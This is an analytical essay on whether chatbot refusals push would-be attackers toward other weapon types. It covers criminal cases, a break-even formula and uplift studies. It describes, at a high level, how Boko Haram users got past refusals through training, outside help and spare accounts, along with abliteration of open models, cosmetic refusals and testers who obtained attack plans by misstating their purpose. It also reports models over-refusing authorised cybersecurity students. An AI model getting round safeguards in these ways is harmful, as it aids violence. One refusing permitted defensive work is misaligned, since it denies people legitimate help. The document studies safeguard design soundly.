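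Displacement may also happen faster with chatbots. Burglars took time to respond when access to the backs of houses was blocked, but a chatbot user can switch to another kind of request in the same conversation, while still angry or working on the plan. A refusal might delay the person if they had to learn about the alternative elsewhere, but not if the chatbot explained it immediately.

The evidence on spatial displacement and diffusion is particularly hard to apply to chatbots. Offenders usually prefer areas they know, so displacement becomes less likely as distance grows. Chatbots have no such distance between them, since a person can open a rival company's model in a new tab and it will look much the same. Yet most of the diffusion in the review by Guerette and Bowers was spatial, and so was all of their evidence that displacement tends to be smaller than the gains.

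Finally, the two kinds of study cover different people. Crime figures count offences, so they include only people who have done something illegal. But many of the people a chatbot refuses have no harmful aim, so even if users often change topic after a refusal, displaced misuse might account for very little of those changes.

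## Do refused chatbot users turn to another kind of weapon?

None of the real cases in this section clearly shows someone switching weapons because a chatbot refused to help with the first one. Some people apparently got answers without a refusal, and others kept asking for what they originally wanted. But there are few cases, and only part of what these people typed is public, so the cases can't show that switching is rare.

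Showing that a refusal shifted misuse to another category requires evidence of four things: the refusal, a later request about a different hazard, an answer that helped, and a causal link between the refusal and the later request. Police and prosecutors often reveal what a suspect asked a chatbot, but they have less reason to publish what it refused. Without that information, nobody can establish even that a refusal occurred.

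### Plots that involved chatbots

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It also analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. The researchers wanted to know whether AI plays a part in preparing attacks, so they excluded its use for propaganda.

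All twelve plots in the collection had support from a chatbot, so it would leave out anyone who met a refusal and then gave up or found a manual instead. It could include someone who failed to get help with explosives but got help with another weapon, which makes it a reasonable place to look for category switching.

A researcher can't tell from a plotter's final weapon alone whether a chatbot's refusal made him switch. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about bombs and later attacks people with a knife. The chatbot may have refused him, or it may have answered and he found the bomb too hard to build. He may also have planned to use a knife all along. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need his requests in order, with the reply to each.

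The public rarely gets that much information. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had "used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack". According to ICCT, the details were still undisclosed two months later.

Twelve plots would also be too few to measure how often people switch, even if the records were perfect and every plotter had been refused. If 22 percent of refused plotters switched, a random sample of twelve would still include no switchers about one time in twenty. These twelve are also not a random sample, since researchers can only study plots that somebody discovered.

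Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, has a longer list of 30 AI-assisted cases that together killed more than 70 people, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. That attack falls outside the region ICCT studied, so the two totals don't necessarily conflict.

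The group says that an engineer for the cell behind the Red Fort bomb used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. If ChatGPT had refused one of his questions, he could have looked for the answer on YouTube and kept the same plan. People who already use several sources have less need to change weapons when one source doesn't give them an answer.

Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts. In one set of results, the models refused 57 percent of the time, but another 15 percent of replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the prompt had asked for. The group calls such refusals cosmetic. Researchers therefore have to read the whole reply. If they only searched a suspect's chat log for phrases of refusal, they would count cosmetic refusals as real ones, even though the user had got the help and had no reason to ask about anything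 else.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, had shot himself inside it moments earlier. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. According to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT*, the explosion came from fuel and fireworks.

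Livelsberger had also asked ChatGPT about explosives, so the case can look like a switch from explosives to something less guarded. Police released slides of questions he had typed several days before. According to a press report copied in the AI Incident Database, he asked about explosives and how to set them off, the legal limits on a type of explosive sold to the public, and where he could legally buy guns, explosive material and fireworks along his route.

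OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT answered Livelsberger rather than refusing him. The company said that the chatbot had responded with information already publicly available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If so, the case lacks the initial refusal that category switching requires. OpenAI also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful instructions, but that describes its intention and doesn't establish that ChatGPT refused any of his requests.

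The account is hard to check. TRT World reports that officials did not disclose what ChatGPT had told him about explosives or firearms. OpenAI had an interest in describing the replies as harmless, and "information already publicly available" could cover anything from an encyclopedia entry to detailed instructions posted on a forum. ChatGPT could also have answered most of his questions and refused one or two.

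Even if the chatbot did refuse something, the refusal may not have caused his choice of materials. He was already asking about fireworks as well as explosives. His questions about legal limits and shops suggest that he cared about what he could buy without breaking the law or drawing attention. If so, restrictions on sales may have influenced his choice more than the chatbot did. The National Academies similarly expected some bombers to adapt when they could no longer buy particular ingredients.

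This is also a guess. An assistant sheriff said a document on Livelsberger's phone showed "a constant evolution of his plans or intents". Someone whose plans keep changing may switch materials because of price or the time he has left, or for no reason investigators can find.

The third part of the test, whether the chatbot's answers helped, is also uncertain. The sheriff said this was the first attack he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. But if Livelsberger could have found the same facts with a search engine, the chatbot may have saved him some time without making the attack any more likely. As a soldier, he may also have known some of those facts already.

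### The shooting at Florida State University

A gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University in 2025. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the state attorney general said, based on an initial review of the chat logs, that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and what time to go to campus to encounter more people.

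The attorney general added that if a person had been on the other end of the conversation, his prosecutors would be charging them with murder. This implies that ChatGPT answered at least some of the questions. But he was announcing a criminal investigation into the chatbot, so he had good reason to emphasize its answers over any refusals.

A developer might put a question about ammunition in a weapons category and one about busy times on campus in a violent crime category, or treat the second as harmless. But according to the attorney general, all these questions served a single plan for a shooting. If ChatGPT had refused the ammunition question and answered the one about campus, its records might show a change of category even though Ikner hadn't changed weapons.

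### The Palisades fire

Jonathan Rinderknecht's case does include refusals. Prosecutors said he started a brush fire in the hills above Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters put it out on the surface, but it smouldered underground and flared up again six days later as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures.

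His first trial, in June 2026, ended in a hung jury. At the retrial, he was found guilty on 20 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Palisades Fire arson retrial*). He faced one count of arson and one of destroying property by means of fire, according to CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*. His lawyer had maintained that he only witnessed the fire.

The refusals came about half a year before the fire and involved pictures. In July 2024, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for an image of rich people dining on one side of a wall while the world burned on the other. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city* describes a transcript in which the chatbot said one request still broke its content policy because it depicted widespread suffering. "That's the reality," he replied. After a refusal, he also swore at the chatbot and told it to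 stick to what it had said at first.

This is a clear case of persistence. The Los Angeles Times' *Palisades fire defendant was spiraling mentally when blaze ignited, ATF agent testifies* reports that the defendant prompted ChatGPT to create more than 40 images of this kind. Some of his requests evidently succeeded, since the judge barred prosecutors from showing the jury the resulting images.

The lead investigator, an agent of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, testified at Rinderknecht's first trial that he had seen no prompts or searches about how to plan a fire. When the defence lawyer asked about searches for ways to start one and purchases of materials, the agent repeatedly said there were none. Prosecutors say Rinderknecht used a barbecue lighter, which does not require a chatbot's help.

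Rinderknecht refused to give investigators his passwords, and they extracted only part of the data on his phone. He also told them that he was running a program that would erase the phone if they tried to break into it. The testimony therefore establishes only that they found no request for help with a fire in the data they recovered.

The agent testified that Rinderknecht had also used ChatGPT to look for the home address and security arrangements of a company's chief executive. A developer would probably put that request in a different category from violent images, but it doesn't show that a refusal led him to switch. The Los Angeles Times doesn't report when he made the request or how ChatGPT replied. Rinderknecht was also angry at the wealthy and had searched the web for material about killing billionaires. That anger could have led to both the pictures and the interest in an executive,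 whether or not ChatGPT had refused anything.

Rinderknecht also used ChatGPT on the night of the fire. Two minutes after calling the emergency services, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire, and made a screen recording of the question. The agent thought he was trying to create a record of an innocent explanation. A rule against helping with arson would not have prevented this use of ChatGPT, because plenty of people might ask the same question for good reasons.

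The table compares the three American cases with the four parts of the test.

| Part of the test | Las Vegas | Florida State | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | OpenAI describes answers with warnings | Attorney general describes advice | Yes, but of violent images |
| Later request about a different hazard | Asked about explosives and fireworks; replies not disclosed | Questions served one shooting | None found about fire; undated request about an executive |
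| Helpful answer | Disputed | Attorney general implies so | None found about fire |
| Caused by the refusal | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

### How Boko Haram responded to refusals

Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in northeastern Nigeria, have described what they did after chatbots refused them. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 in-person interviews with 27 of them. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her findings.

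The former members said both of the movement's main factions had used AI to plan attacks, repair weapons, improve explosive devices and review operations afterwards. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The tools sometimes refused to discuss weapons, explosives or attack planning, but the former members described these refusals as manageable.

Selected users were trained to get past refusals. If that failed, they asked outside trainers for help. If a company blocked an account or it became risky to use, they moved to another. These were all ways to get the original request answered. HSToday gives no example of a refusal leading a user to drop a request about explosives and ask about another kind of weapon.

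Boko Haram's resources made it easier to keep trying after a refusal. Each faction had a specialist AI unit with paid subscriptions on several platforms, and contacts linked to Islamic State helped to manage the accounts. Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders, and one session had some 30 to 50 people. Someone acting alone has none of this support, so if he can't get past a refusal, he may be more inclined to give up or try something else. The group's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a lone user would do.

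The movement also had its own reasons to stay with explosives. Its members already knew how to build bombs and wanted better ones, so an answer about a different weapon would have been of little use to them. People tend to keep to what they know, as criminologists found with burglars.

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some interviewees said Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but the group's use of AI remained limited to conventional weapons. Boko Haram was bombing people years before chatbots existed, so it would probably have asked about explosives however chatbots handled other subjects. To support the idea that strict screening of chemical and biological questions pushed the group back towards bombs, we would need evidence of a request for help with a mass-casualty weapon, a refusal, and a turn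 to conventional weapons that would not have happened otherwise.

A switch would also be hard to recognise in a company's records because of how the group organised its questions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to commanders or to the AI unit, whose members typed them in and passed the answers down. One account could therefore carry questions from many people about many subjects. If a refused question about explosives came just before one about drones, the second might have come from a different commander who knew nothing of the first. That would not meet the test, which requires the same person to make both requests.

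In interviews, former members may misremember what happened or repeat what others told them, and since access was restricted, some of the 27 may never have typed a prompt. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or assess whether the same methods would work against the newest safeguards.

ICCT overstates this evidence when it says that Juelich's research demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass all of the chatbots' guardrails. HSToday reports the more modest finding that safeguards did not consistently stop organised misuse, and ADF Magazine refers to users who got around "some safeguards". The difference matters because users might switch to another hazard if they could bypass only some safeguards, but would have no reason to if they could bypass them all.

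### Changing the chatbot instead of the weapon

Boko Haram's users could also choose between several companies' products. Daniel Byman, a terrorism researcher at Georgetown University, said in a news report excerpted by the link blog skybrian that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid the companies' guardrails. This is a move between AI systems (displacement of place) rather than between kinds of weapon.

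Similarly, in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich argues that strong safeguards at one provider do not make society safer if other companies don't care about safety: "We are only as strong as the weakest one." Taken literally, this is too strong, because some people will not look for the weakest provider, and those who do lose time. Her claim fits a trained group with accounts at many providers better than an angry teenager with one app on his phone.

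A user could also turn to a model whose refusals have been removed. Outsiders can use free tools to strip the safeguards from an open model, a process known as abliteration. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that, in a test by Tech Against Terrorism, one of Meta's open models scored 97 out of 100 on the group's safety benchmark before abliteration and about 3 after. In one month of 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

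Someone with such a model can ask about any weapon, so they have no reason to switch from their first choice to another. Few terrorists may be aware of this, though. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. CBS News does not make clear whether this finding covers all the models tested or only the altered ones. It probably covers only the altered ones, because the same organisation had already counted 30 plots in which people used AI, including some in which they used ChatGPT.

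If extremists rarely use altered models even though they can easily get them, then people won't necessarily take an easier route when one exists. Likewise, users who are refused won't necessarily switch to a hazard that the chatbot screens less strictly. But models that run on people's own computers, where no company keeps a log, are much harder for investigators to detect, which may partly explain the lack of evidence that extremists use them.

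### What account bans can reveal

Developers are best placed to see what users do after a refusal because they hold the logs. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its responses to misuse can include disabling an account, blocking others connected to it and cooperating with the police. Anthropic described a mix of automated safeguards, its own threat intelligence staff and partners outside the company. Developers also publish threat reports on some of the misuse they have stopped.

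A threat report could document category switching if it included the refused request, the user's next request and the chatbot's reply. A statement that the company banned an account for seeking help with weapons doesn't include these details. The number of banned accounts is even weaker evidence, since it depends on how hard the company looks for misuse as well as on how people behave.

Bans also interfere with the behaviour a researcher would want to observe. If a company disables an account after a request about a biological weapon, the user can't then ask about incendiaries from the same account. They may do so from a new one, and unless the company links the two, its records will show one user who stopped and another who was interested in incendiaries from the start. OpenAI's ability to block related accounts implies it can sometimes make that link. A group that prepares spare accounts,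 as Boko Haram did, presumably tries to prevent that link from being made.

A more basic problem is that developers may not notice users who switch weapons. Suppose a company has a classifier for biological weapons and nothing comparable for incendiaries. A user who keeps asking about biology will set off the classifier repeatedly, while one who moves to incendiaries may never set off another alarm. The company's list of banned accounts could then consist almost entirely of persistent users, even if switching were common.

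Human review would correct some of this bias. If a flagged biology request leads an investigator to read the rest of the account's history, the investigator can find the incendiary question too. Anthropic also told the Washington Examiner that its safeguards refuse requests tied to violence, attack planning and building explosives, so hazards outside the classifiers' scope may still be monitored. The remaining bias depends on how many flagged accounts people read and how long they keep monitoring them afterwards.

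### Why simulated users cannot settle the question

The closest research on what people do after an unhelpful reply is *Useless but Safe?*, in which Zheng and colleagues simulated users with innocent aims. Some of these simulated users moved to a related subtopic, which is at most weak evidence that real people who are refused help with one kind of weapon turn to another.

But the researchers had included pivoting in the list of things a simulated user might do. How often it happens in such a test depends on the instructions and on the model playing the user, so the rate is not an estimate of how often real people pivot.

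The pivots also served the original purpose. For example, the marketing student's follow-up question would have helped with the same assignment. Someone who moves from explosives to incendiaries has to accept a different way of causing harm, with different materials and a different chance of success. Whether they will depends on why they wanted explosives, and a simulated student has no such motive.

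Simulating a user with a harmful aim would also be of little use for finding out whether a real person, once refused, makes a second request about another kind of weapon. A language model told to play a frustrated bomber would predict from its training text what such a person might type, but it would not fear arrest or lose its nerve overnight, as a real person might. The simulation would still be useful for testing whether a chatbot answers the second request, since that depends on the chatbot.

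*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* also doesn't show whether users who are refused help with one weapon ask about another, because it studied sensitive conversations in which a person may want comfort or an opinion rather than a weapon.

### Who is missing from the evidence

The cases that become public don't represent refused users in general, because they involve people who carried out an attack or whom police caught preparing one. Someone who asked about a bomb, was refused and lost interest would have done nothing to attract the attention of a court or a researcher.

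An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help 1,000 people who want to harm others with explosives. Of these, 900 give up, 80 keep trying to get help with explosives and 20 switch to incendiaries. The police later learn of eight of the 80 who persisted and five of the 20 who switched.

| What they did after the refusal | Refused users | Known to police |
|---|---|---|
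| Gave up | 900 | 0 |
| Kept asking about explosives | 80 | 8 |
| Switched to incendiaries | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 13 |

A researcher with complete chat logs for the 13 known cases would find that five of them, or 38 percent, had switched, although the true rate is 2 percent. But if the police recorded only the weapon in each plot and not the refusals, all five switchers would seem to have wanted incendiaries from the beginning. Case studies of the same thousand people could therefore show frequent switching or none, depending on what the police recorded.

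Investigations add to the problem because they start with an attack and look for evidence about that attack. In the Palisades trial, both sides wanted to know whether Rinderknecht had looked up ways to start a fire, and neither had much reason to ask whether a chatbot had once refused to help him with something else. Prosecutors used his prompts as evidence of a motive, which is how jurors learned that ChatGPT had refused some of his image requests.

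The evidence is also scattered. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner, says that AI companies may notice suspicious users, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports and researchers may learn from interviews, but that nobody has a safe way to combine this information. A switch from one kind of weapon to another is especially likely to be missed if the user also changes chatbot company, because the police may then learn of both requests only by seizing the person's devices.

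## When would displacement cancel the benefit of a narrow safeguard?

We can calculate how many refused users would have to switch to another weapon before a safeguard did more harm than good, although nobody knows how many actually switch. If the two weapons are about equally deadly, moderate switching could cancel the benefit, but if the screened weapon could kill vastly more people than the alternative, the safeguard may be worth having even if everyone switches.

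### The break-even switching rate

Call the screened hazard A and the less guarded one B. A safeguard on A averts harm equal to the number of users it stops (N), times the uplift they would have received in A, times the severity of A. It adds harm equal to the number who switch (M), times the uplift in B, times the severity of B. With U for uplift and S for severity:

harm averted = N × U(A) × S(A)

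harm added = M × U(B) × S(B)

The two are equal when the share of stopped users who switch is

M ÷ N = (U(A) × S(A)) ÷ (U(B) × S(B))

U is a change in the probability of a successful attack, and S is the harm such an attack does, for example in deaths. N includes only people who intend harm. M includes only those who asked about B because of the refusal and then got the chatbot's help. Since M can't be larger than N, a break-even rate above 100 percent means the safeguard does some good even if everyone switches.

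Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a related calculation that a developer could use to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release. The developer estimates the harm expected with the safeguarded chatbot and subtracts the harm expected if the chatbot did not exist. But the calculation covers one class of risk at a time. If someone abandons a biological weapon because getting past the safeguards takes too long, the estimate falls, even if he then turns to a different kind of attack. Clymer and colleagues also count a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which would exclude many attacks with an incendiary device.

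### A biological weapon and an incendiary device

All the figures in this example are invented. A chatbot refuses to help 1,000 people who want to make a biological weapon. Its help would have raised each person's chance of success by one in a million, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The refusals therefore prevent 100 expected deaths.

The same chatbot does help with incendiary devices. Its answers raise a person's chance of a successful attack by two percentage points, and each successful attack kills two people. If all 1,000 users switched, they would cause 40 additional expected deaths, and the safeguard would still prevent a net 60 expected deaths. Displacement would cancel the benefit only if 250 percent of users switched, which is impossible because at most 100 percent can.

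If the uplift for the biological weapon is one in ten million instead of one in a million, and nothing else changes, the refusals avert ten expected deaths instead of 100. Then 250 switchers, a quarter of the refused users, are enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure a probability of one in a million well enough to rule out a tenfold error.

Expected deaths can also differ greatly from what people would observe. With the original figures, the 1,000 refusals together have only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a biological attack, while complete switching would lead to about 20 extra fires. Anyone who looked back would almost always find the extra fires and no prevented attack, even though the safeguard would still be the better choice for a developer trying to minimise expected deaths.

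### Explosives and incendiary devices

The result is less clear when the weapons are similar. In another invented case, the chatbot refuses to help 1,000 people with explosives. Its help would have raised each person's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, and an attack with either weapon kills two people, so the refusals prevent 20 expected deaths. If help with incendiaries still adds two percentage points, the benefit would be canceled if 500 of the 1,000 people switched to incendiaries, a break-even rate of 50 percent.

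But people can already find a lot of information about starting fires, so the chatbot may add less than that. If it adds only half a percentage point, the break-even rate rises to 200 percent, so the safeguard is worthwhile even if everyone switches.

| Invented case | Expected deaths averted per refused user | Expected deaths added per switcher | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon to incendiary | 0.10 | 0.04 | 250% |
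| The same, with a tenth of the uplift for the biological weapon | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Explosives to incendiary | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| The same, with a quarter of the uplift for the incendiary | 0.02 | 0.01 | 200% |

The explosives example also assumes that the two weapons are equally deadly, which may be wrong. *Resilience of German clinics in amok and terrorist situations*, a study of hospitals' preparedness, counts terrorist attacks on medical buildings worldwide from 1970 to 2017. Bombings other than suicide and car bombings killed 452 people in 348 attacks, or about 1.3 per attack. Attacks with fire or firebombs killed 24 people in 176 attacks, or about 0.14 per attack. On those averages, a bombing killed more than nine times as many people as a fire attack. At that ratio, the break-even rate in the original explosives example would rise from 50 percent to about 475 percent.

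The averages probably exaggerate the difference in deadliness for people who switch. Many people who set fire to a clinic may have wanted only to damage the building, while someone who turns to fire after failing to get help with a bomb may still want to kill. In the example, the break-even rate reaches 100 percent when explosives are only twice as deadly as incendiaries.

### How much a chatbot adds to public information

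Uplift is hard to estimate when the information is already public, as it was in GAO's covert tests. Anthropic objected that the tests didn't compare the results with what someone could do without a chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

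The two sides disagree less than this suggests. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. GAO's tests are evidence that someone who switches to a less guarded hazard may get an answer, but they can't measure how much the answer adds to that person's chance of success, which the formula also requires.

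The plans also contained mistakes. One proposed date did not match a scheduled event, and other answers included inaccurate maps or omitted high walls around a target. An attacker who relied on the plans could do worse than one who had researched the site himself, though a visit would reveal most of the errors.

Even so, a chatbot can provide uplift without supplying any new facts. Clymer and colleagues estimate how a person's chance of success rises with the time they spend, and how much time different people are willing to spend. Suppose ten people in a thousand would spend a month researching an attack, but a hundred would spend a day. A chatbot that used only public information to cut the research from a month to a day would let 90 more people finish it. Most of them might still never carry out an attack.

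### A laboratory trial of uplift

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that has everything except the chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

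The researchers had turned off the models' safety classifiers, so the difference between the groups approximates the uplift a classifier could withhold. This makes the trial particularly relevant to the break-even formula.

Only four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. On four of the five individual tasks, more people succeeded with language models than without. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with language models and 55.3 percent without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group. The language-model group also got further through the procedures, with more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

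Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

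The break-even formula uses the difference between two probabilities, so their ratio has to be converted. For the three core tasks, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 percent of people succeeded without a language model, that ratio implies an uplift of about two percentage points, with a range from a loss of two points to a gain of nine. The break-even rate is proportional to the uplift in A, so it would be just as uncertain.

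The trial was too small to rule out that chatbots provide uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the share that did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial also did not measure the chance of an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. Real attackers would find most of this harder. But they might also be more skilled or have better models, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Developers have released more capable models since the trial.

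Language models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and programming problems related to biosecurity. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The groups were small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing the programming tasks.

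The contrast with Hong and colleagues suggests that much of the advantage in answering questions correctly does not carry over to laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory trial, including those who had language models, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learning to handle cells need to see it done.

No comparable trial appears to exist for explosives or incendiaries, so the uplift in B is even less certain. Simple weapons require less practical skill, which could make a good answer more useful. But people may also be able to succeed without the chatbot, which would reduce its uplift. The biology results can't show which effect is larger.

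Displacement can also do harm when the chatbot adds nothing to the second weapon. Someone who turns to fire because of a refusal may already know how to start one. The uplift in B is then zero, so the formula gives zero added harm even though the refusal led to the fire. To include such cases, we would have to compare the person's overall chance of success with each weapon. Uplift is still the right measure for deciding whether to screen incendiaries too, because a second refusal could withhold only what the chatbot would have added.

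### The argument for narrow screening

Supporters of narrow screening, including Anthropic, argue that the worst possible harm is concentrated in a few categories. Under the formula, screening for a weapon in one of these categories would keep a large benefit even if many people switched to simple weapons, as long as the screened weapon could kill many thousands of people and the chatbot provides meaningful uplift. But the formula multiplies severity by uplift, so if chatbots barely increased a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, the benefit could be small however deadly the weapon. The laboratory trial did not rule this out for mid-2025 models. Anthropic would presumably answer that safeguards need to be ready before a model provides more uplift.

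The other part of the argument is that broad screening burdens legitimate users. This affects whether developers should extend a narrow safeguard, but not whether the narrow safeguard does more good than harm. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot receives a million harmless questions about fire and 100 from people planning an attack. If a classifier catches all 100 but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless questions, or 10,000, about 99 of every 100 blocked questions are harmless.

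The wider safeguard might still be worthwhile, since a wrongly blocked question usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time and a successful attack can kill people. A developer would have to compare the total burden of wrongly blocked questions with the harm that the wider safeguard would prevent, including attacks by people who wanted incendiaries from the start as well as by those who switched to them.

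### The argument against narrow screening

Critics can point out that simple attacks are much more common. *Terrorist bombing*, a medical review from 2006, describes conventional explosives as terrorists' most common tools and says these explosives have caused far more deaths and injuries than chemical or biological incidents.

More recently, *The Rising Use of Fire as a Weapon* (2023) reported that incidents involving arson or fire as a weapon rose by 56.9 percent between 2019 and 2020 in American cities of more than a million people. Incidents with improvised incendiary devices at government facilities rose by 210 percent. These increases cover a single year, when there was widespread unrest in American cities, and a small rise can look large when it is given as a percentage without the underlying counts. They also predate ChatGPT, so chatbot refusals can't have caused them.

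The number of past attacks doesn't appear in the break-even formula. A weapon may be common because many people choose it from the start, so past attacks are weak evidence of how many people would turn to it after a refusal. They are better evidence for screening requests about simple weapons regardless of displacement.

Past deaths are also a poor guide to the value of preventing a rare catastrophe. In the biological example, the safeguard had a one in 1,000 chance of preventing 100,000 deaths, and a record of past attacks would probably contain no such event. *Terrorist bombing* attributes the popularity of explosives partly to stricter control of nuclear, biological and chemical stockpiles. If that is right, those controls may have kept deaths from such weapons low, and relaxing them could be dangerous.

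Critics can also argue that users can easily find dangerous requests that a strict but narrow safeguard doesn't cover. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes tests of ten leading chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eight of the chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

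These results are evidence that gaps exist, but they don't show displacement. If gaps are easy to find, though, a larger share of the users who want an alternative will get one, which raises the switching rate. In the original biological example, a higher switching rate would reduce the safeguard's benefit but could never cancel it. In the original explosives example, the safeguard would do more harm than good once more than half of the refused users found the gap and received help.

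## How can developers limit displacement and measure it?

A developer can make category switching harder by screening for more hazards, by judging what users seem to want instead of which weapon they name, by remembering earlier refusals, or by wording refusals so that they don't suggest a substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do something like each of these, mostly for other reasons. Neither appears to have published a test of whether any of these measures reduces switching. They could test this with data they already hold, although they would miss people who leave for another chatbot.

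### Screening more hazards

Developers can close a gap between explosives and incendiaries most directly by screening for incendiaries too. A user who switches to incendiaries then faces a second classifier, whatever purpose they state and whichever account they use. Developers can add a hazard to their screening when they see a reason to, as Anthropic did with cybersecurity.

The main objection is that there is always another neighbouring hazard. Some attackers use vehicles and kitchen knives, and no chatbot could screen every question about renting a van. Each new classifier also blocks some harmless requests. If ten classifiers each blocked 0.1 percent of harmless requests, with little overlap, together they would block about 1 percent. Most of those requests would come from people who work on subjects close to the hazards.

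Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale measured this burden in cybersecurity in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). They collected 2,390 single-question conversations from a national competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request came from someone with permission to do the work. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all from 2024.

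The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The models refused most often for some of the most useful work, such as making a system more secure (43.8 percent) and analysing malicious software (34.3 percent). They never refused to help read system logs, a task that involves little attack-related language.

| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
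|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorisation, among requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Models more often refused students who said they were authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, or take them as a sign that the request is sensitive. When the researchers rewrote the requests without these statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer the identical request the next time.

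The 50 percent figure is weak evidence because the published percentages imply that only about ten conversations contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation. The first two rows compare different requests, so riskier tasks could explain part of those differences.

The study's refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals with a program that searched for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it counted 50 percent as refusals, while human raters counted 35 percent. The sample can't have been typical, since the program found refusals in only 12.2 percent of all the conversations, but the program clearly overcounted. The study also tested models that are now two years old, so it can't show how today's cybersecurity classifiers treat the same requests.

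Even so, developers who extend strict screening to fire should expect something similar, because fire investigators and film crews have to use the same words as arsonists. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) recommends that developers treat authorisation as a signal built into the system instead of a claim in the user's message. Anthropic's vetting programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences are one way to do this. They help people who can plan ahead and prove who they are, but not a student with one question.

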